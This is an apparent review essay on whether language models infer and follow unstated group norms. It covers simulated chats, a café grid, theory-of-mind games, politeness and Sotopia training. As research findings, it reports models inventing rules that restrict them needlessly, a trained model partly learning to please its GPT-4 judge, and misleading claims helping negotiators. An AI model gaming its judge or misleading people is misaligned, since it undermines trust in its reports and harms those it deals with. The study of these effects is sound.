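Compliance also varied with the kind of norm. It was 61% for norms that required one symbol or fixed phrase, 32% for norms about the whole message, such as its length, and 17% for norms that required an exact number of uses of a word. Some of these failures probably have little to do with discovering the rule, since a model can identify that "true" must appear exactly twice and still write it the wrong number of times. The prompts may have caused others, because the contrastive module's editing prompt asks for plain text with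 no special characters, which conflicts with any norm that requires a symbol or an emoji.

Other differences are harder to explain. Two norms differed only in the made-up word the model had to open with. Using direct edit, Qwen3 8B opened with the required word 62% of the time when it was "gramblix", but less than 2% of the time when it was "zorbax". Wynn and colleagues suspect that success depends partly on which patterns a model already produces fluently.

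### Copying what nobody requires

In the next experiment, individual members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. In the researchers' example, the norm is to include a smiley, while one member writes in lower case and another likes exclamation marks. A newcomer with normative competence would adopt only the smiley.

The newcomers copied the habits too, and models that were better at following the norm also copied the habits more. Many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the theory-of-mind module correctly identified the norm, which was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as required. It invented purposes for these items, such as using the lightning bolt to mark paragraphs. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which give more weight to sanctions, copied somewhat less.

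Copying everything is reasonable when it has no downside, so a newcomer that doesn't know why nobody answers can safely adopt every habit it sees. Children also copy pointless actions, and psychologists think they do so because they believe the actions are expected. But children copy less when a pointless action has a downside for them.

Wynn and colleagues therefore penalized copying. They limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and the modules about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet had little room left for its answer. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply with almost every combination of model and module. With Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before, both fell by more than half. Both fell most where copying had been most common, and the researchers conclude that the models kept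 copying. The sonnets may also have made the real norm harder to spot, which could explain part of the drop.

The conversations contained the evidence the models needed to tell many of the members' habits from the norm. Members kept answering each other even though they had different habits, and a habit that one accepted member lacks can't be a condition of acceptance.

It is less clear how far these results apply to human groups. A program can check whether a message contains a tick symbol, but many norms concern timing, tact or who may criticise whom. The group members were models that always enforced a single rule with the same two words. People let some breaches pass and often hint at disapproval, for example with a cooler tone. The newcomer was also a very small model, and apart from the test of Claude Sonnet with a memory, the study provides little evidence about the strongest models.

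### Stronger models in a simulated café

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published a test of stronger models. The newcomer moves around a grid laid out as a café, among five to nine scripted agents, and has to run a simple errand, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. The café has one of 50 hidden norms, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, queuing in a zigzag, or sitting in the area reserved for one's shirt colour.

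An agent can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on it for one turn. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each breach, as many as it earns for the whole errand, so it never gains from one. At every step, the model writes down its current hypothesis about the norm, and this reveals to it that there is a norm to find.

After 200 steps, the researchers held the model's last stated belief fixed and gave it new errands on which the shortest route would break the norm. The table shows how often the newcomer completed an errand without breaking the norm. The last column shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol when the researchers told it the norm beforehand.

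| What the norm governs | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents may go | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100.0% |
| How or when they move | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 84.8% |
| How they queue | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Who gets a seat, door or area | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All norms | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

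GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than twice as often when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in buildings with a different layout (51.3%), which suggests that it had learned something more general than a route through one café.

People's score of 88% counts only the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, and Li and colleagues used the best performance because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks at all.

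The models learned mainly from their own breaches. Their beliefs improved most after they received a red cross themselves, less after another agent received one, and hardly at all after they watched others behave correctly. The set-up may explain part of this, because the prompt also highlighted the newcomer's own sanctions, and the memory dropped steps without a sanction after ten turns. But it can't explain all of it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a red cross, and its ten-step memory would have held about 30 of them at any time, on average. The model gave up the belief only when one of its own moves received a red cross.

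In this café, a single unpunished move was enough to disprove the belief, because every breach brought a red cross. Human groups are less consistent. In the survey by Rai and colleagues, people expected strangers to do nothing about a breach 60% of the time. If a group overlooks each breach with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, then the probability that it overlooks *n* breaches of a real norm in a row is

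0.6ⁿ.

One unpunished act is therefore only weak evidence against a norm, but six in a row would happen less than 5% of the time if the norm were real. An agent in a human group would need to count such acts, but the models in the café made almost no use of them, even when a single one was conclusive.

Li and colleagues also tested for the indiscriminate copying that Wynn and colleagues had found. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed that the norm was about a door. A stronger model can therefore ignore many irrelevant habits, at least for norms it can learn without them.

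The models still tended to infer too many rules. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the separate rules were neither stated nor implied by the norm. For instance, Claude correctly described one queue but added an exit route and areas to avoid. An agent that follows nonexistent rules may not offend anyone, but it restricts itself unnecessarily.

Training on similar problems helped only a little. When the researchers trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type, its success rate rose from 0% to at most 13.7%. The model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

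### Following examples in a group chat

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) uses more lifelike norms than ticks and zigzag queues, in 38 synthetic group chats. Depending on the group, members answer a yes/no question with one word, respond to bad news with a practical question and no sympathy, or never apologise for an obvious mistake. Many of these norms are the opposite of how a chatbot behaves by default. The model reads 20 to 34 messages, in which other members follow the hidden norm two or three times, and then writes the next message.

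One chat belongs to a team of software engineers, and the model plays Tariq, who looks after the team's systems. Early on, Marcus asks for the command that bypasses the cache on a test build. Chloe doesn't give it, but says the contributing file explains it. Later, Javi asks about the pass mark for a certification exam, and Elena refers him to the exam provider's website. When Elena asks what time another team's release starts, Javi points her to the release calendar. Finally, Javi asks which category to choose when claiming the education allowance.

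The norm in this example is to answer a basic factual question by saying where to find the answer. Qwen2.5-72B, which had received no hint about norms, broke the norm by naming a category. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had received a hint, followed the norm by replying, "That's documented in the HR wiki under the expense reimbursement guidelines." The judge, also a language model, checked only whether a reply followed the norm, not whether it was true or useful, so this reply could pass even if the wiki had no such page.

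Winiarek and colleagues gave eight models each scenario with four prompts. In one, they just asked for the next message. In another, they told the model to reply only to the latest message, and in a third they also asked it to consider the group's tone and local habits. In the last, they said the conversation might contain "a repeated local pattern or norm", without saying what it was. The models replied three times to each prompt, and a scenario counted as a success if at least two of the three replies followed the norm.

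The average success rate was 33.2% with the plain prompt, 32.6% when the prompt said to answer the latest message, and 32.2% when it mentioned tone and habits. Only the explicit hint about a pattern or norm raised the rate, to 46.1%.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told of a possible norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
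| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Most of the improvement came from two models. The average of the other six rose only from about 30% to 34%, and with the hint, all six failed some scenarios they had passed without it. Each of the 38 scenarios is worth 2.6 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

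Scores with the plain prompt are low partly because of how the researchers chose the scenarios. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview each draft scenario with the examples of the norm removed, and discarded the scenario if the model's reply followed the norm anyway. This keeps a model from getting credit for its usual politeness, but it also means that models may not break two-thirds of the norms they meet in real chats. The researchers acknowledge that selecting scenarios in which a Gemini model failed may have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with the plain prompt and so exaggerated its improvement. Claude Fable 5's improvement is less likely to be exaggerated in this way.

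Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the replies, including its own. A human checker agreed with it on 85 of 100 sampled replies. Gemini passed 29 of the 100 and the human passed 38, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher than reported. The overall pattern stayed the same when Claude Opus 4.8 rejudged the replies. The study gives no human scores for comparison.

### Failing to look and failing to find

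An agent can miss a local norm because it can't infer the norm or because it doesn't try. In the group chats, the problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 seems to have been mainly that they didn't try. One general sentence about a possible pattern or norm was enough for them to follow most of the norms, so they must have been able to infer those norms from the earlier messages. Winiarek and colleagues also tried telling models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the replies, which could raise success to nearly 100%. Without such prompting, the models usually treated the earlier messages as background to the question rather than as examples of how to answer it.

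In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the newcomer that had only a memory may have failed for the same reason. Nothing in its instructions suggested that the silence was a penalty for breaking a rule. Most of the modules added both a procedure and the information that there was a norm to find, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the procedure. A newcomer with a memory and one sentence about a possible rule would have been a useful comparison.

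The café is better evidence of inability. The models there knew a norm existed, had a strong incentive to follow it and could watch the others for 200 steps, yet the best of them failed almost half the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both tests. It followed 84.2% of the norms in the group chats after a hint, but completed only 24.0% of its errands in the café without breaking a rule. One likely reason is that the chat norms resemble ways of talking found in the model's training text, while a rule about even-numbered turns has few parallels there. The café test also requires a model to track positions on a grid, which has little to do with social skill.

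The tests also reward different behaviour. In the group chats, a model can succeed by imitating how other members replied to similar messages. A model that copied every habit of the group would do well unless a habit conflicted with the norm, so the chats can't show whether a model distinguishes a norm from a habit. The newcomers in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues did worst at this distinction. The chats also end after one reply, so nobody responds to a breach, whereas *SCENE* (2026), a similar benchmark, has the group react to the newcomer's mistakes.

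A developer can easily tell an agent to look for local patterns, although the effect depends on the model. Getting the agent to learn from what happens to other people is harder. In an open-source project, anyone can read the submissions that maintainers have accepted and rejected. A careful newcomer would compare them before submitting anything and might notice, for example, that maintainers always close changes nobody had discussed first. The models in the café learned little from comparable evidence. An agent that learns mostly by breaking rules itself would have to submit something unwelcome first, and a volunteer would have to spend time rejecting it.

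## Why do models that know a norm often fail to act on it?

People usually break a norm they know because following it is inconvenient, but language models can do so even when following it would be no harder than breaking it. A model answers a question about a situation and chooses an action on separate occasions, and nothing guarantees that it will use the same knowledge for both.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

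In a classic test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. Language models have taken many tests of this kind and have often done well.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that theory-of-mind tests suit people better than models. When a person can predict what someone will do, testers assume that the person would use the prediction when dealing with them, but they can't assume this of a model. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict what others do literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "knowing-doing gap".

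In their experiments, Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by the share of a partner's moves that the model predicts correctly. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward a model misses by not responding to its partner in the best way. Over *T* rounds, this is

regret = Σ (*r\*ₜ* − *rₜ*), for *t* = 1 to *T*,

where *rₜ* is the model's reward in round *t* and *r\*ₜ* is what the best response to this particular partner would have earned.

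Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is to play paper every time, which earns 1 point a round. A player who chooses at random averages 0 points, which is 1 point a round less than the best response, so their regret is 1 per round.

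| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

At rock, paper, scissors, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted nearly all of its partner's moves but played barely better than chance. It would have won almost every round by playing the move that beat the one it predicted. Instead, models like this one chose each move about equally often. Game theory recommends this against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it is a poor strategy against a partner whose moves the model can predict.

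Reminding a model of its prediction did not solve the problem. When Riemer and colleagues put Mixtral's prediction into the prompt before it chose a move, its regret was still 0.64. They also told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to play. Its regret was 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed getting the highest reward. The simple program in the table, which had to learn everything from the game, did better than that. So these models had trouble working out what to do even when the relevant fact was in the prompt.

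By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length before answering, played almost perfectly but predicted its partner's moves poorly when asked. So a model's answers can understate its ability to adapt as well as overstate it.

This model did much worse in some games against partners that reacted to its moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the other player's last move, it predicted 88.9% of the partner's moves but had a regret of 4.79 points a round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program. A player who always defects would get a similar result, because it could easily predict that its partner would defect too but would never discover that cooperating would score more points. People also react to how they are treated, so an agent that irritates a maintainer may correctly predict a curt reply without recognising that its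 own conduct caused it.

Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough for some purposes, such as advising a person who will make the decision. The models they tested are now old, and current ones would probably have no trouble with a partner that always plays rock. But a newer model's high score on questions about other minds is still not evidence that it will adapt to the people it deals with.

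### Deciding which mug someone means

Norms also help people understand requests. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when there is one clean mug and two with leftover coffee. The person probably wants the clean one. If people were clearing up after an event, the same request would more likely refer to the dirty ones. The request doesn't specify which mug, so the listener has to apply an unstated norm about clean and dirty things.

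Abrams and colleagues built a test called SNIC from such cases. They wrote 120 scenes, asked 210 people which object the speaker meant, and kept the 51 scenes in which the object that fitted the norm won or tied the vote. They then used a program to vary the objects and settings, producing 9,000 scenes that cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to clear up a hazard or a dirty item first.

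The researchers tested twelve models, most of them small, and described each scene both in ordinary language and in a formal notation that removed any doubt about which objects were present. On average, the models chose the expected object 44% of the time. When the researchers added a list of the norms to the prompt, the average rose to 70.5%.

| Model | Without the list of norms | With the list |
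|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Phi-3 14B | 51.5% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.6% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 12.0% | 26.6% |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a strong knowledge of implicit norms but could follow norms once they had them. GPT-4.1's score of 99.6% is good evidence that the models could follow norms they were given. The claim that they lacked the knowledge is more doubtful, since it would be surprising if GPT-4.1 didn't know that people cook with clean utensils. The list gave the models the rules, but it also reduced the countless considerations that might bear on a request to a handful, and either change could have caused the improvement.

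The scores without the list also look worse than they are, because people did not agree about the right answers. Participants could select more than one object, and in the 51 scenes the researchers kept, only half of the responses named the expected object alone. Another third named it along with others, and about a sixth left it out. When two hazards or chores competed for attention in a library, 31% of responses named only the expected object. A model that chooses differently in such a scene may have made a reasonable guess about an ambiguous request. Still, GPT-4.1's improvement shows that it could apply these norms far more consistently than it did without the list.

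### How training produces a default manner

A model also needs some reason to depart from its default manner, and the way developers collect feedback during post-training can make this manner quite uniform. The raters who compare replies typically don't belong to the team or forum where a reply would appear. If two-thirds of them prefer a softened refusal to a blunt one, a model that learns to earn the highest ratings does best by softening all its refusals rather than two-thirds of them, unless the feedback also teaches it where people prefer bluntness. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its earlier behaviour, which weakens the effect without removing it.

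In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) directly compared the politeness of models and people. In their scenarios, someone asks the speaker for an opinion on a performance, such as a presentation, that the speaker privately rates from zero to three hearts. The speaker either has no stated goal or wants to be informative, kind, or both.

In the first experiment, models chose among eight answers, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible", and the researchers compared their choices with those people had made in an earlier study. Larger models reproduced much of the human pattern. GPT-4o's choices had a rank correlation of 0.75 with people's, compared with 0.11 for the smallest Llama model. Like people, a large model preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when it had to be both honest and kind about a dreadful performance. But when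 the goal was only to inform, models sometimes still softened bad news, while people often said "was bad". Models also tended to give the same answer every time, whereas people's answers varied.

In the second experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own replies. Zhao and Hawkins classified the politeness strategies in these replies using a standard scheme from linguistics. Positive politeness builds rapport through compliments and expressions of interest, as when a reviewer writes "I love your creativity here." Negative politeness uses hedging and indirectness to avoid imposing on the listener, as when a reviewer is "somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal."

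Both people and models paid more compliments as the performance improved. People also hedged less, but the models kept hedging and phrasing things indirectly even when the speaker had loved the performance. The difference was clearest when the goal was to inform. Hedged praise can mislead because a listener may think the speaker is holding back criticism.

Another 156 people then compared replies without being asked to look for particular strategies, and they preferred the models' replies to the human ones in 66% of trials. The models did best when the goal was to inform, which was also when their hedging differed most clearly from people's.

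This doesn't show that readers like hedging, because the mix of strategies in the replies they preferred did not differ significantly from the mix in those they rejected. Zhao and Hawkins could not identify why readers preferred one reply over another, but suspect that some paid little attention to the goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. A reader judging one short reply to an imaginary person is also in much the same position as a rater in post-training. The result shows that models write replies that such readers like, but not that a team would want to receive them every day. On the SCENE benchmark, models likewise favoured elaborate answers over concise ones.

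Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training models to be harmless taught them to avoid imposing on people, but their data do little to confirm this. In the multiple-choice experiment, they tested two large models before and after post-training. The correlation with people's choices hardly changed for Qwen 2.5 72B (from 0.65 to 0.66) and rose slightly for Llama 3.1 70B (from 0.66 to 0.73). The free-writing experiment, where the excess hedging appeared, included only post-trained models.

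Models also differ in their defaults. When given no goal, GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when the goal was to inform, while Llama 3.3 70B answered most like a speaker trying to be both informative and kind. If post-training is the cause, its effect depends on the developer's choices.

Post-training may also hinder adaptation by teaching a model to obey a developer's instructions. The forum post *system prompts vs partner adaptation in llms* reports that following instructions may compete with adapting to the user. If a developer tells an agent to be warm and thorough everywhere, the agent could struggle to fit into a group that is neither.

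### Practice with simulated partners

If post-training can teach a model an unsuitable manner, more training might correct it. Most attempts use Sotopia, a simulated environment in which two models play characters with private goals. In one scenario, Sam wants Mia to join a trip, and Mia has already declined once. A judge scores each character on seven dimensions, mainly how far it achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. Others include believability, the effect on the relationship, and breaches of social rules.

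*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, in this environment. The model learned first from conversations in which GPT-4 played both characters, then from those of its own conversations that GPT-4 judged most successful. GPT-4 and human annotators then rated how well the agents achieved their goals in 14 difficult scenarios.

| Agent | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
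|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |
| Mistral 7B after training | 5.71 | 4.29 |

After training, the small model scored almost as high as GPT-4 when GPT-4 did the rating, but about a point lower when people did. GPT-4 rated both agents higher than people did, by 0.64 points for itself and 1.42 for the trained model. The model had learned partly to perform better and partly to behave in ways that GPT-4 rates highly.

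The training did help, and people also rated the trained model higher than the original Mistral on several dimensions that the training had not targeted, including gains of 1.91 points for its effect on the relationship and 1.11 for keeping to social rules. But anyone relying on the model judge would have greatly overestimated how close the agent came to GPT-4.

Later work addressed a different problem, which is that a score for a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks helped. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a language model divide the credit among individual remarks and score each one on several dimensions, so that a remark that only built rapport could also receive some credit. They note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. Achieving a goal is therefore a poor measure of good conduct by itself, though it remained their main measure.

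Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, divide the credit with a method from game theory called the Shapley value. They remove some of an agent's remarks from a conversation, simulate how it would continue, and have a model score the outcome. A remark's credit is the average difference it makes when they add it to different combinations of the others. Suppose an agent makes a friendly remark and then an offer, and simulated conversations score as follows:

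| Remarks included | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Friendly remark only | 3 |
| Offer only | 5 |
| Both | 8 |

The friendly remark adds 1 point by itself and 3 when the offer is already there, so its credit is the average, 2. The offer adds 3 points by itself and 5 after the friendly remark, so its credit is 4. The two credits add up to the full gain of 6. The friendly remark gets more credit than the 1 point it adds by itself because it makes the offer more likely to succeed.

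This training raised the small model Qwen 2.5 7B's score for achieving its goal in the difficult scenarios from 5.90 to 7.18, with GPT-4o playing the other character. GPT-4o itself scored 6.97. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length, scored lower, at 6.70 and 6.20. Feng and colleagues infer that social intelligence requires different abilities from analytical reasoning.

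However, GPT-4o was also the judge, and the small model was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, so it may have scored higher because its style was familiar. Feng and colleagues put the earlier Sotopia-RL method at 6.68 in this comparison, but Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for it on the difficult scenarios, almost the same as the new method's score. Differences in set-up between papers can evidently change scores by as much as the improvements they report.

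Feng and colleagues did consult expert annotators, who found that the trained model's replies were more strategic and that the new method assigned credit better. But a strategic reply is not necessarily considerate, and the main scores still come from GPT-4o. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), in which a model learns by playing every character, uses GPT-5 to judge all seven dimensions.

Researchers often justify using a model as a judge by citing the original Sotopia study. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), for example, notes that this study found GPT-4 could stand in for human judges on the dimensions it uses. Wang and colleagues showed that relying on GPT-4 is much less reasonable when the models being judged have trained on its ratings, though it may be reasonable for other models.

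*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* also had the same characters meet repeatedly. Agents with a simple memory got worse at achieving their goals as the episodes accumulated, while people continued to do well. Practice in separate conversations may therefore prepare an agent poorly for working with the same colleagues for months.

### Grice's maxims as instructions

A simpler remedy is to put norms into the prompt. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) did this with Grice's maxims in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*. Their GPT-4 agents helped a person collect a gem from a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. Of the 55 instructions the researchers used, 20 were clear and the rest were incomplete, impossible, irrelevant or ambiguous.

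One agent's prompt explained the maxims and told it to identify which one an instruction violated before responding. If the person left something out, the agent had to infer it from the grid and the person's likely goal. If the instruction was impossible, irrelevant or ambiguous, it had to offer suitable alternatives and ask. The other agent received the same information about the grid and the same advice to consider the person's intentions, but no maxims.

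In one case, the person asked for "the red keys" when there were three, and two red doors blocked the way to the gem. The agent with the maxims noticed that the request gave no number, worked out that the person needed two keys and fetched the nearest two. The other agent brought only one.

Overall, the agent with the maxims in its prompt took 95% of the correct actions, compared with 75% for the agent without them. Its replies were also shorter, averaging 228 characters instead of 401.

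The comparison can't show that Grice's maxims caused the improvement, because the first agent also had an extra step, diagnosing the instruction before acting, and its 14 worked examples included such diagnoses. A different checklist might have worked just as well. In its diagnoses, the agent also wrongly judged three of the 20 clear instructions to be incomplete.

The evaluation is weak on the social side because the paper's main author scored the replies for relevance and clarity, and no independent person rated what it was like to work with either agent. This matters because the method relies heavily on clarifying questions, which can annoy people, as Garfinkel's students found. An agent that asks about every ambiguous request might ask which mug the speaker wants when everyone else in the kitchen would know.

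### Three explanations for the gap

*SI-Bench* (2025) uses conversations between people to test whether a model fails because it misunderstands the situation or because it can't turn a correct understanding into a suitable reply. The experiments suggest that the cause varies with the model and the task, and there are at least three plausible explanations.

Missing knowledge is the simplest explanation. It accounts for some failures with local norms, such as those in the simulated café, but is much less convincing for widely shared norms. Models predict ordinary American manners well. On *NICE* (2026), a Chinese test of 137 items, five leading models had higher overall accuracy than a human reference group, but they were consistently weak in communication, including conversations that last several turns.

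A model may instead have the knowledge but fail to recall it. This fits the group chat results, where a one-sentence hint was enough for two of the models to follow most of the norms. It may also explain much of GPT-4.1's improvement on SNIC. A short prompt helps such a model, but someone has to foresee that a norm will matter, and people are least likely to think of mentioning unstated norms.

Recalling the relevant knowledge is not always enough for a model to act on it. Llama 3 70B, for example, knew its partner's next move and still chose badly. Stronger models seem to fail this way less often, at least when the rule is explicit and directly implies the right action.

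The remaining possibility is that training has made the model prefer another style. The best evidence is the persistent hedging that Zhao and Hawkins found, because the models otherwise adjusted to the speaker's goal and opinion. Instructions can override this preference, since models in the group chats could imitate the members when told to. The preference takes effect when nobody gives such an instruction, as is usual for an agent working unsupervised.

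Researchers could separate these explanations better by testing one model on the same scene several times. They would first ask it what the group expects, then have it act with no hint, with a hint that a norm may apply, and with the norm stated. A model that can't identify what the group expects lacks the knowledge. One that acts correctly only after the hint had the knowledge but needed a reminder. If the model identifies the norm correctly and still writes three courteous paragraphs to a group that answers in one word, the most likely cause is its default style, and more information about the group won't help much.

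## Why are short written replies misread?

An agent that knows what a group expects still has to interpret what its members write, and even people find this hard. Pollmann and Roos (2025), in *I get u*, repeat an example from an earlier study of miscommunication, in which someone answered a text message with "K." The other person asked whether they were mad, because the reply was only one letter. They weren't, and wanted to know why anyone would think so.

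A terse reply has few words and no softening, whatever the writer feels. It is also brusque if its wording is blunt enough to sound rude to an outsider, as a maintainer's "Closing. See the contributing guide." may well be. In both cases, the reader has to decide what the missing words mean, which depends on what people in the same setting normally include.

### How people usually refuse

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, have found that people build refusals differently from acceptances. *Preference Organization* (Pillet-Shore, 2017) gives the example of a woman named Ann, who answers two invitations from a friend. When the friend suggests that Ann come and see her sometimes, Ann says "I would like to" before the friend has finished speaking. When the friend invites her for coffee that same morning, Ann takes an audible breath, laughs, and says that the offer is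 awfully sweet. She then says she doesn't think she can make it, explaining that she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

Analysts call an acceptance a preferred response and a refusal a dispreferred one. The terms describe how people usually construct such replies, not what they privately want, so someone who dreads a party can still accept in the preferred way. The delay in a refusal gives the other person time to improve the offer or to see the refusal coming. The reason given is usually that the speaker is unable to accept, which avoids suggesting that they are unwilling. According to Pillet-Shore, a person who refuses quickly, or without softening or a reason, can sound rude, while someone who accepts after a pause can sound reluctant.

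Submitting code is much like making an offer, and closing the submission is like refusing it. The maintainer gives a reason of sorts by pointing to the guide, but doesn't express thanks or regret. A contributor who expects refusals like Ann's will wonder why these are missing, and annoyance is an obvious explanation.

On the telephone, a short pause before a reply predicts a qualified answer better than it predicts a refusal. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) measured 195 replies to requests, invitations and similar proposals in recorded calls. The most common gaps before acceptances and refusals did not differ systematically, and refusals became the more likely response only after about 0.7 seconds. Hedged or qualified wording became more likely after gaps of more than 0.3 seconds, in both acceptances and refusals.

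People follow a similar pattern when texting, but with longer delays. In the 329 exchanges analysed in *Dispreferred responses when texting*, replies that took more than a minute were much more likely to be refusals. But a volunteer maintainer may take a week to answer anything, so on a project's website a delay can't do much to soften a refusal, and the softening has to come from the wording.

### How much politeness a refusal needs

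The most influential account of softening comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which builds on Goffman's idea of face. Brown and Levinson divide face into positive face, the wish for other people's approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. Criticism threatens the first and a request threatens the second. Speakers estimate how serious the threat is and choose their words accordingly. As Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, explains, the estimate is a sum of three quantities:

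*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*W* is the weight of the threat, *D* is the social distance between the speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is the size of the imposition. People expect more softening as the weight increases. The table lists Dimitrova-Galaczi's examples from most to least softened.

| Strategy | Getting someone to wash up |
|---|---|
| Hint | "I wonder if we have any clean dishes." |
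| Negative politeness, which leaves the hearer free to refuse | "Could you do the dishes?" |
| Positive politeness, which appeals to solidarity | "How about washing the dishes for us?" |
| Bald wording | "Wash the dishes." |

Experiments have confirmed parts of this account. Pinker (2007), in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, reports that the size of the imposition and the relative power of the two people matter, but that a single scale is too simple. People tend to match the kind of politeness to the kind of threat, so they stress friendship when they criticise a friend and deference when they ask for a large favour. They also rate hints as much less polite than deferential requests. A hint can make the speaker seem devious and leaves the listener to work out what the speaker wants. A maintainer who hinted that a submission was unwelcome would probably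 not seem kinder than one who said so directly.

The formula also suggests why a maintainer and a contributor might disagree about what is polite. The social distance is the same for both, but the maintainer has more power. The maintainer decides whether the code goes in, so the contributor has more reason to write deferentially. A newcomer who writes three grateful sentences and gets five words back may feel slighted, even though the theory predicts this kind of exchange.

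Brown and Levinson also allow for situations where people drop politeness altogether. HEC Paris' *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) describes bald wording as usual when urgency or efficiency matters more than face. Merrison's *Politeness in Task-Oriented Dialogue* accepts that working on a task can justify bald wording, but adds that people sometimes have to look after each other's face during the task too.

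An expert who is short of time can have good reasons not to soften a refusal. If a maintainer closes 30 submissions a week, spending two extra minutes softening each refusal would take an hour of unpaid time that could have gone into reviewing code. Softening can also obscure the decision. A contributor who reads that a change "may not be quite the right fit at the moment" could reasonably send it again next month. The maintainer has seen the same mistake many times and knows that the guide explains it, so five words seem like enough, but the contributor sees only a single reply about their own work, without that context.

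### Hearing one's own tone

Writers who leave out softening words may still believe they sound neutral. In *Egocentrism over email* (2005), the psychologist Justin Kruger and three colleagues tested how well people predict how their messages will come across. In one experiment, participants sent a partner short statements, some sarcastic and some serious, by email or as voice recordings, and predicted how often the partner would recognise which was which.

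Senders expected their partners to be right about 78% of the time, whether the message was an email or a voice recording. Partners who heard a recording were right about three-quarters of the time, close to the prediction, but those who read an email were right only 56% of the time, which the researchers described as not much better than chance (NYU Stern, *Prof. Justin Kruger's research on conveying emotion through email is featured*, 2014).

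Kruger and colleagues attribute the error to egocentrism. While typing, a writer hears the sentence in the intended tone and forgets that the reader won't. General optimism can't easily explain the result, because it should have inflated the predictions for voice recordings too.

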